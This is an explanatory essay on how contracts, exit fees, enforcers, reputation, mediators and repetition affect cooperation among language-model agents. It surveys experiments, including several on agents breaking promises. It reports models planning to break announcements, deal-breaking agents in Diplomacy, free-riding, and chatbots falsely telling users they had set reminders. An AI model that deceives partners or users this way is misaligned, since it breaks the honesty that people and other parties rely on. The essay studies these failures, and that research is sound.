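In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) call a group of situations "incontractible" if a contract can't distinguish between them and no single plan is best in all of them. They adapted the idea from the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't provide for everything that might happen.

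Hidden choices cause a similar problem. Suppose a contract stops both agents from exceeding fifty requests a minute, but the service can't measure how much work each request takes. An agent that sends heavier requests gains 0.25 and costs the other 0.75:

| | B sends light requests | B sends heavy requests |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends light requests** | 2, 2 | 1.25, 2.25 |
| **A sends heavy requests** | 2.25, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

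This is another prisoner's dilemma inside the contract. Both agents send heavy requests and get 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would get without a contract but less than the 2 they could have had.

Huang and colleagues proved that if a contract leaves gaps of this kind, self-interested agents will on average fall short of the best total payoff. Their proof assumes that in some situations no contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the important question is how often it holds. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when the parties can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

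Agents that care about each other's payoffs can close the gap. In Huang and colleagues' model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all the agents. Without a contract, defecting in the reference table raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the total by 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1. With the contract, sending heavy requests raises its own payoff by 0.25 and lowers the total by 0.5, so λ only has to exceed 0.5. The contract also protects a considerate agent, which gets 1.25 instead of 0 when it meets a selfish one.

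The researchers tested five language models in prisoner's dilemmas where each agent also chose how much hidden effort to make. The models negotiated contracts, which the researchers turned into code and enforced. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but scored only about 40% on a measure of efficiency, because they withheld effort. Agents told to maximise the group's payoff scored almost 100%. In games without hidden effort, the gap between the two kinds of agent was 16 percentage points instead of 60, and could have been due to chance.

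This supports the idea that agents exploit whatever a contract leaves out. It is weaker evidence that contracts need specially trained prosocial agents, because models given neither instruction achieved 87% with an enforced contract, compared with 9% without one. Much of the gap came from telling agents to be selfish. A rival company might do that, and Huang and colleagues note that one selfish agent can ruin cooperation among prosocial ones. They suggest that agents could check each other's code for prosocial instructions, but this would require transparency that language models mostly lack.

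### Leaving for a fee

An agent may get an opportunity that its contract didn't foresee. In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed that automated agents make "levelled commitments", which either party can leave by paying a fee agreed in advance.

Suppose a seller agrees to supply a part for 10. The part is worth 14 to the buyer and costs the seller 4 to make, so the buyer gains 4 and the seller gains 6. Before delivery, there is a 30% chance that somebody else will offer the seller 25 for the same part. If the seller can leave for a fee of 5, it accepts the offer and gains 25 − 4 − 5 = 16. The expected gains are:

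- Buyer: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3
- Seller: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 16 = 9

Both do better than with a binding contract. (This assumes that a buyer who loses the part gets only the fee.) The size of the fee determines how they share the benefit:

| Exit fee | Seller leaves for offers above | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit not allowed | Never leaves | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
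| 5 | 15 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 26 | 4 | 6 |

Any fee between 4 and 15 leaves both the buyer and the seller at least as well off as they would be under a binding contract. If the fee is exactly 4, the buyer's loss, the seller leaves only for offers above 14, so the part always goes to whoever values it more. With no fee, the seller would leave for an offer of 11.

The parties could instead renegotiate when the offer arrives, but that takes time, and the buyer could demand almost all of the 15 points the seller stands to gain. A fee sets in advance what the seller must pay to leave.

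The same reasoning applies to the payment t in the purchasing agents' contract. A payment slightly above 1 is enough to stop ordinary flooding, but it doesn't fully compensate the other company, which loses 2. In the earlier case, a rush order makes flooding worth more to A for one minute. With t = 2, B loses nothing, and A floods the service only if that minute is worth more than 4 to it, the two companies' combined earnings from holding back. With t = 10, A would hold back even if the minute were worth 11. With a suitable fee, B also has no reason to punish A afterwards.

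Exit fees can tempt each party to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the seller has an outside offer of 17, and there is a chance q that the buyer also wants to leave. Both must decide at the same time, and if both leave, the fees cancel. The seller's gains are:

| | Buyer stays | Buyer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays** | 6 | 18 |
| **Seller leaves** | 8 | 13 |

Leaving is worth 8 + 5q to the seller and staying is worth 6 + 12q, so the seller stays if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the buyer reasons similarly, they may both stay in a deal that both want to leave. Sandholm and Lesser analysed this kind of waiting and found that levelled commitments can still make both parties better off than binding ones would, and can make some deals possible that neither would otherwise accept.

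### The life of a commitment

Once agents can leave, transfer or change their agreements, they need to keep track of which ones still apply. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, described a commitment as something one agent owes another, and listed the operations that can change it. Suppose purchasing agent A has promised B that it will stay under fifty requests a minute for a month:

| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
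|---|---|---|
| Create | A | A makes the promise |
| Discharge | A | A keeps to the limit until the month ends |
| Cancel | A | A withdraws early and pays any exit fee |
| Release | B | B tells A that it no longer needs the limit |
| Delegate | A | A passes the duty to the agent that replaces it |

If B releases A from their agreement and A then sends eighty requests, A has done nothing wrong. A log of requests alone would make this look like a breach, so the agents also need a record of releases and cancellations.

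Delegating a commitment changes who owes the duty, unlike delegating a decision to a mediator. This is useful when a company retires an agent in the middle of a contract. But B should have to approve the replacement, or A could pass its duty to a new agent with no money or reputation to lose.

Agents also need to notice when a contract no longer suits them. In a simulated fishery, Huang and colleagues found that language models renegotiated provably inefficient contracts in only about 12% of the rounds in which they could.

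### Who enforces the agreement

A payment of t deters flooding only if somebody can detect a breach and collect the money. The main options differ in what they can check:

| Enforcer | What it can verify | What it can miss | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Actions taken through its own service | Conduct elsewhere | Routine, through usage limits, charges and suspensions |
| Escrow | That the money is there and the agreed approval has arrived | Whether the approval was deserved | Common in online marketplaces; standards for AI agents are recent |
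| Smart contract | Payments and records on its blockchain | Anything outside the blockchain | Established, mainly for financial transactions |
| Secure hardware | Which program is running on a chip | How that program will behave | Available from major chipmakers, mainly to protect data |
| Court | Documents, logs and testimony | Breaches too small or anonymous to pursue | Established for companies, including those that use automated systems |

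The quotation service is the natural enforcer for the purchasing agents because it already counts their requests and can slow down an agent that exceeds its limit. The companies would still have to trust the service's operator, who would have a reason to overlook flooding if the service charged by the request, and to find breaches if it kept the penalties.

Escrow ensures that a defector can pay, because a third party holds the money from the start. The deposit must cover everything an agent could gain before somebody stops it. If the service checks its log every ten minutes and the agents play one round a minute, A can gain 10 points before it pays anything, so a deposit of 1.25 is far too small. ERC-8183, the proposed Ethereum standard for escrow, still depends on an evaluator's judgement.

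A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when its conditions are met. Neither party can stop it unless the code allows this, so it is good at enforcing simple agreements about digital money. But it can't count requests to a quotation service, so somebody has to supply the count, and whoever does can decide who pays.

Translating an agreement into code is another source of error. Huang and colleagues had a language model write the code for each contract in their experiments, but they had no measure of how closely the code matched the agreement. They took inspiration from the "Ricardian contract", which pairs code with a text in ordinary language. The code carries out the agreement as closely as possible, and a court settles disputes by reading the text.

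Program equilibrium and mediators need a guarantee that the published program is the one that runs, and secure hardware could provide it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, and the other company compares this with the version it has inspected. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the agent has a second account or runs another program elsewhere. The companies also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

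Courts can consider questions that the automated systems can't, such as whether A meant to flood the service or what "reasonable use" means. They can also seize assets beyond a deposit. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a lawsuit costs far more than one minute of slow quotations, so suing is useful to the purchasing companies mainly when breaches add up to a large loss and the companies can identify who was behind them.

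## What happens when language-model agents are given these mechanisms

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each lead selfish agents to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested all four on the same language models. The models cooperated much more under contracts and mediators than under reputation systems.

### The theorem and the test

The researchers first proved a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. With a mediator or a contract, players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also make this possible if δ is high enough. In each proof, players aim for the better outcome and fall back on the worse equilibrium if someone deviates.

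The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as everyone defecting throughout and refusing any contract, and the proof doesn't imply that a language model will find the better equilibrium. The result for reputation also requires an unlimited record of an agent's past partners, their past partners and so on, but models in the main experiments saw only the last three rounds. For shortened records, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so the threats that sustain it may not be credible.

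The experiments included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral names. Under every mechanism except reputation, where partners change each round, every possible combination of models played each game three times. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

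One of the four games was the reference prisoner's dilemma. In the public-goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point. The contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the players, so each point contributed returns only half a point to its contributor. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

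With δ at 0.8, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all of them:

| Game | Everyone cooperates | Lone defector | Everyone defects | Smallest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (player who shares) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |

### Which mechanisms worked

Tewolde and colleagues compared the games on a payoff scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The simpler reputation system showed a partner's recent games. The fuller one also showed the games of that partner's past partners, and of their partners.

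| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Simpler reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

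Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It also tended to pick its action at random, to "stay unpredictable", even after working out that one action was always better.

Under contracts, the average payoff can be high even when it is divided unequally among the models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, because other models paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56. In the public-goods game it got 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if everyone defected. Its results in that game varied enormously between repetitions, but they suggest that a model can sign a contract that benefits the group but leaves it worse off.

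### What happens when successful models spread

Companies will probably run more copies of the models that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a calculation in which more successful types become more common. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population gain a larger share of it. If one model earns 1 point more than another, its share grows by roughly 10% relative to the other's at each step.

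| Mechanism | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

(The calculation needs a payoff for each combination of models, which the reputation experiments don't provide because partners keep changing.)

The calculation removes GPT-4o when there is no mechanism, because GPT-4o cooperates with models that don't cooperate. With a mechanism, the models that cooperate with each other do best, and those that exploit others eventually have none left to exploit. In one public-goods population with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest.

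The result for repetition is encouraging because repetition needs no outside enforcer, but it depends on which models are in the starting population. If the only strategies were grim trigger and permanent defection, cooperation would take over at δ = 0.8 only if more than a quarter of the population started with grim trigger. A platform with more defectors than this test had could move toward defection instead. The calculation also can't introduce new strategies, such as a model trained to exploit the six in the experiment.

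### Why the results were so unequal

The size of the δ a game needs can't explain why repetition worked badly in some games. The models scored 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma, which needs the lowest δ, and 0.89 in the trust game, which needs the highest.

Part of the problem is that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game, even when they knew they would probably play again. One such model may be enough to stop a group cooperating, and because these three are half of the six models, only a quarter of pairs and an eighth of groups of three include none of them.

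Contracts and mediators are less vulnerable to this because the researchers had each agent propose a contract or a mediator's rule, then had all the agents vote on the proposals, with ties broken at random. One good proposal could therefore help every agent. For example, if two agents each have an independent 80% chance of designing a good contract, at least one does so 96% of the time. If they each have the same chance of playing a repeated game well, both do so only 64% of the time.

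The models often designed good contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and in the public-goods game 94% did. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble with mediators, because they didn't consistently delegate even when a good mediator was available.

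In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states its payments openly, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation system, an agent has to read a list of past games, judge what they imply about its partner and guess how future partners will judge its own move.

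Some evidence fits this explanation. The fuller record did worse than the simpler one, although agents need the extra information to distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified one. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their decisions. Under the reputation systems, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, and few mentioned reciprocity. The reasons models write may not determine their choices, but their behaviour showed the same problem. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

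In a stag hunt, which the researchers included for comparison, the two reputation systems did best, averaging 4.96 and 4.89 points out of 5. Contracts did worst of the mechanisms, at 4.33. These results are harder to explain if long records were simply too confusing, because the records should then have caused trouble in this game too.

I think the mechanisms differ in how much each agent must assume about the others. Once the agents have signed a good contract, each agent does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. In a repeated game, an agent has to believe that its partner is likely enough to reciprocate. Under a reputation system, it has to believe this about strangers. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating, so it is easier to trust strangers, and a contract adds complexity without solving much.

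#### The puzzle of lower δ

Under the simpler reputation system, a higher δ seemed to make cooperation harder, although it should make it easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. Under the fuller system, the payoffs were 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41, a less clear pattern. Repetition showed no consistent effect.

The way the researchers calculated the averages could explain some of this. They ran the games for a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by its chance of taking place. A lower δ therefore gives more weight to the early rounds, when models cooperated more. Suppose agents earn 2 points in the first round and 1.2 in every later one. Their weighted average is 1.44 at δ = 0.7 and 1.28 at δ = 0.9, even though they behave the same way in both cases.

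#### Limits of the comparison

As Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge, three repetitions are too few to conclude much about any particular pair of models, so the averages across many pairs are more reliable. They also tested only one or two designs of each mechanism. For example, a reputation system that labelled agents as in good or bad standing might work much better than one that listed their games. The contracts were enforced perfectly and for free, which favours them over repetition. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so they are older than the leading models of late 2026.

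### Repeated play on its own

Researchers have studied language models in repeated games for longer than they have studied the other mechanisms, but the findings vary with the model and the opponent.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues had language models play repeated games against each other, simple human-like strategies and people (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 2023 preprint of the same title reported that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. Continuing to defect is the most profitable response to a partner that never retaliates, though it can look like a grudge. On the reference table, it earns 3 points a round instead of 2.

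By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, found that early models were especially forgiving compared with people, according to Tewolde and colleagues. Tewolde and colleagues also found that changing δ, which affects how long the game is likely to last, made little difference to how models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they cite a 2026 study by Pal and others with the same result. This suggests that the folk theorem may be a poor guide to the models' behaviour, because a player who responds to incentives should take the game's likely length into account.

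Models can still play these games well. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, they matched and sometimes beat the best of 240 established strategies in a tournament like Axelrod's.

#### Newer models and known endings

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. If players reasoned backwards from the end, they would never cooperate, but many of the models did:

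| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round 9 and then always defected, as would players who build trust while it is useful. Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually cooperative in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be reasoning backward from the last round. An opponent that expected Claude to cooperate in the last round could profit by defecting then.

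Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, a difference of about 88 percentage points. For GPT-5 Nano, the difference was about 1 point. On the reference table at δ = 0.8, cooperating with a model is worthwhile if the opponent's move causes a difference of more than 62.5 points. If the opponent's move causes the difference seen in Claude Opus 4.6, cooperating with it is worthwhile, and would still be if it forgave up to about 30% of defections (92.8 − 62.5). Two agents that forgive as rarely as Claude Opus 4.6 did could take a long time to recover from a single mistake.

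Cooperation also changed between versions of the same company's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that updates its purchasing agent could therefore unintentionally disrupt a working arrangement. By these figures, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would about double defection, although Affonso writes that it would mean 33 times more.

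The ranking of models is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Affonso tested nine of the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, only once in each situation and only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may therefore be due to their different opponents. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the number of games. But the wide variation between models is probably real, since *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* also reports substantial differences between model families.

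#### Adding rivalry between groups

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether repeated play produces more cooperation when teams also compete. They ran tournaments with three small open models, using six copies of one model in each tournament and sometimes dividing them into two teams. For two of the three models, agents cooperated most when they played repeatedly with teammates and also competed against the other team.

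The change in instructions, rather than the rivalry, may have caused this. Agents were told to seek the highest personal score in the tournaments without teams, and to seek a high group score as well in those with teams. Two teammates add 6 points to the group's score if both cooperate, but only 5 if one defects. The new instructions therefore gave agents a direct reason to cooperate with teammates.

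### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Models that reason better can be less cooperative. Tewolde cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. Another study that year, by Guzman Piedrahita and others, found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public-goods games, relying on others to contribute to a shared benefit.

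Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect in one-shot games. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which could pass on the tendency to defect.

Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning show little difference. Under repetition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without it. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. Affonso also found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did, so how the developer trained the model seems to matter more than whether reasoning is turned on.

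Free-riding earns an agent more points when the public-goods game is played only once, so it isn't always a failure of reasoning. When the game is repeated, free-riding can be a mistake, because the agent may lose half a point in every later round.

### When copies defect together

Agents may also fail to cooperate because their reasoning is too similar. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents that could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total rewards. Anthropic didn't say which models it used, how many games they played or whether the agents were told when the game would end, so the cause is unclear.

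Each agent may have worked out the best moment to betray the others without allowing for the others reaching the same answer. On the reference table, an agent that plans to defect alone expects 3 points, but if its partner defects in the same round, both get 1. Defecting one round earlier doesn't help if an identical partner does the same.

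## Whether language-model agents keep their promises

The agents in Anthropic's experiment ended up defecting even though they could talk to one another. Promises help in a social dilemma only if agents keep them when nobody enforces them. An early large test of this used game-playing agents that weren't language models.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. A player's armies can support another player's moves, so players gain by making deals. They negotiate before each round and then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep a deal.

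In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them two simple protocols for making deals about the next turn. The first let a pair of agents agree not to attack each other, and the second let them agree on the exact moves of all their units. The agents chose deals by simulating how the game might unfold under each. When deals were binding, negotiating agents won up to 56% more often than agents that did not communicate under the first protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the second.

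The researchers then let some agents break their deals. These agents used simple methods to choose their moves, yet won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their deals. To counter them, the researchers made other agents retaliate against any agent that broke a deal. When most players retaliated, the simple deal-breakers won less often than agents that kept their deals.

A deal-breaker that adapted to these retaliating opponents did best by breaking its deals very rarely, but it still had a slight advantage over them. Retaliating against a broken deal also hurt the retaliator, so agents that were free to learn had some reason to stop retaliating. Penance avoids this problem on the reference table because the victim gains from the punishment.

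### Promises that researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on six games, each played once:

| Game | Choice | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | The bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | One volunteer is enough, and everyone prefers it to be somebody else |
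| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0–5 fish | The lake collapses if the total catch is too high |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | Everyone shares the pool, including those who give nothing |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward |

The researchers told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three to five, and extended this to groups of up to ten for the three games with two options. On average, models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made little difference.

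A model that ignored its own announcements would have broken them more often than this average. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, so such a model would break half of them in games with two options and five-sixths in games with six, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements at all three main group sizes, so it seems to have ignored them.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model is honest either. In the weakest-link game, Qwen3-30B almost always stuck to its announcement, but in about 80% of its decisions it could have gained by changing its effort without harming the group.

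Shi and colleagues also sorted the broken promises by who gained, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced:

| Type of breach | Agent's own payoff | Group's result | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | 19.3% |

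The averages hide large differences between models. In the public-goods game, GPT-5 took every opportunity for a selfish breach, while Qwen3-30B took none.

Even a "win-win" breach can be dangerous when several agents commit it at once. Suppose two players have announced that they will volunteer. If one withdraws, its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the other still saves the group, but if both withdraw, everyone gets −5. The researchers tested one model at a time, so this couldn't happen in their experiment, but it is a serious risk for copies of the same model.

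GPT-5.1 then rated the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. This is weak evidence about what the models noticed, because they hadn't made the promises themselves and had been told to give only brief reasoning.

### Promises the models made themselves

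In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games and made their own announcements. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action after seeing any earlier announcements, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others. It received those ratings before the next round. The researchers tested 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, with 20 trials of ten rounds for each.

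In the 18 combinations where all five agents ran on the same model, the rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. It ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that they had already planned:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
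|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Claude always kept its promises in the weakest-link game. The theory of cheap talk would predict this, since an agent that expects everyone else to make the maximum effort does best by making it too. GPT-5.2 and Llama sometimes broke their promises even in this game.

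Across all 18 combinations, agents had planned about four in five of their breaches. But a plan is only text the model wrote, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the process that produced the action. The instructions may also have raised the figure, because each agent had to state separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. Agents also saw their plans again before acting, so an agent that was merely consistent with its earlier text would appear to have planned its breach.

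#### Honesty without cooperation

Some agents broke far fewer of their promises as the ten rounds went on. GPT-5.2's breach rate in the public-goods game fell from 97% to 5%, and Claude's in the diner's dilemma fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then stayed between 12% and 28%. Llama hardly changed in the bar game, where it broke at least 95% of its promises in every round, and GPT-5.2 got worse in the volunteer's dilemma, where its breach rate rose from 10% to 33%.

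Greater honesty didn't always bring more cooperation. By the last round of the public-goods game, GPT-5.2 agents averaged 5.03 points, barely more than the 5 they would get if nobody contributed. They had mostly stopped promising to contribute. Claude agents became honest too, but their average rose from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5 if everyone contributed everything.

#### Why a breach rate doesn't measure harm

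The diner's dilemma most clearly shows the difference between breaking a promise and causing harm. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order cheap dishes, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If all order expensive ones, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. But switching to an expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill, so ordering the expensive dish is the dominant strategy.

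GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke almost all their promises in this game, but in opposite directions:

| Model | Usually announced | Usually ordered | Average payoff | Payoff if all had kept their word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 | 2 |

The Llama agents said they would act selfishly but then cooperated, and they earned more than the equilibrium payoff of 2. They still gave one another an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5. A reputation system that recorded only whether agents kept their word would therefore rate these cooperative agents very poorly. It would also need to record what each agent did to the others.

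#### Groups that mix models

Llama usually fared badly in the diner's dilemma when it was the only agent of its kind:

| Group | Llama's average payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, announcing first, and four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, announcing first, and four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order expensive ones gets a payoff of −1.8, and each of the others gets 3.2. The averages therefore fit Llama ordering the cheap dish about 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, while the others always ordered the expensive one. Llama lost even more when it announced last, although it had heard everyone else's announcements.

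Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own behaviour to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. The losses are clear, but this explanation is less certain. Llama agents playing together announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, so they weren't adjusting their behaviour to the announcements in that case. And when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents scored higher, with 4.38 points to 1.53.

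Mixing Claude with GPT-5.2 caused no such losses. A lone Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents each earned 2 throughout. At first almost all of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, although their earnings did not change.

A company that wants its purchasing agent to make unenforced agreements would therefore have to test it with the models it will deal with. The ten-round games may also understate how well agents keep promises when they have a reputation to protect, because the planning instructions described a single round and didn't mention future ones.

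### Promises an agent can't perform

An agent may also break a promise because it never had the means to keep it. Suppose purchasing agent A promises to stay under fifty requests a minute for a month, but its deployment erases its memory after every session. A may plan to keep the agreement and still have no record of it the next day. A threat of retaliation won't help A remember the agreement, though it might persuade A's company to give it memory that lasts between sessions.

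In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that chatbots make to their users but can't keep. For example, a chatbot may say "I will remind you tomorrow" when it runs only in reply to a message and has no scheduler. An observer can tell from the chatbot's tools and settings, without waiting until tomorrow, that it can't send the reminder.

The researchers gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder, watch for an event or remember a preference. They varied the tools, the persona, and whether the model received a description of what it could do after the conversation. One model extracted any promises from the replies without seeing which tools were available. Fixed rules then decided whether the agent could keep each promise, with a model judging the few unclear cases. Tang and colleagues counted three kinds of failure:

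- **Empty commitment:** the agent promises something that it has no means of doing.
- **False claim:** the agent reports that it has set a reminder when it hasn't.
- **Unanchored promise:** the agent has a scheduler and promises a reminder, but never uses the scheduler.

Four open-weight models with 8–14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no description of their limits. Empty commitments accounted for 37.2 percentage points and false claims for the other 8.7. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies.

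The 45.9% figure is probably somewhat high. In a sample of 400 human labels, the automatic checker caught 92% of the failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were real failures. Tang and colleagues corrected for the false alarms but not for the missed failures, and put the rate at no less than 31.5%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. Slightly more than half came from templates, which produced failures about twice as often as requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands.

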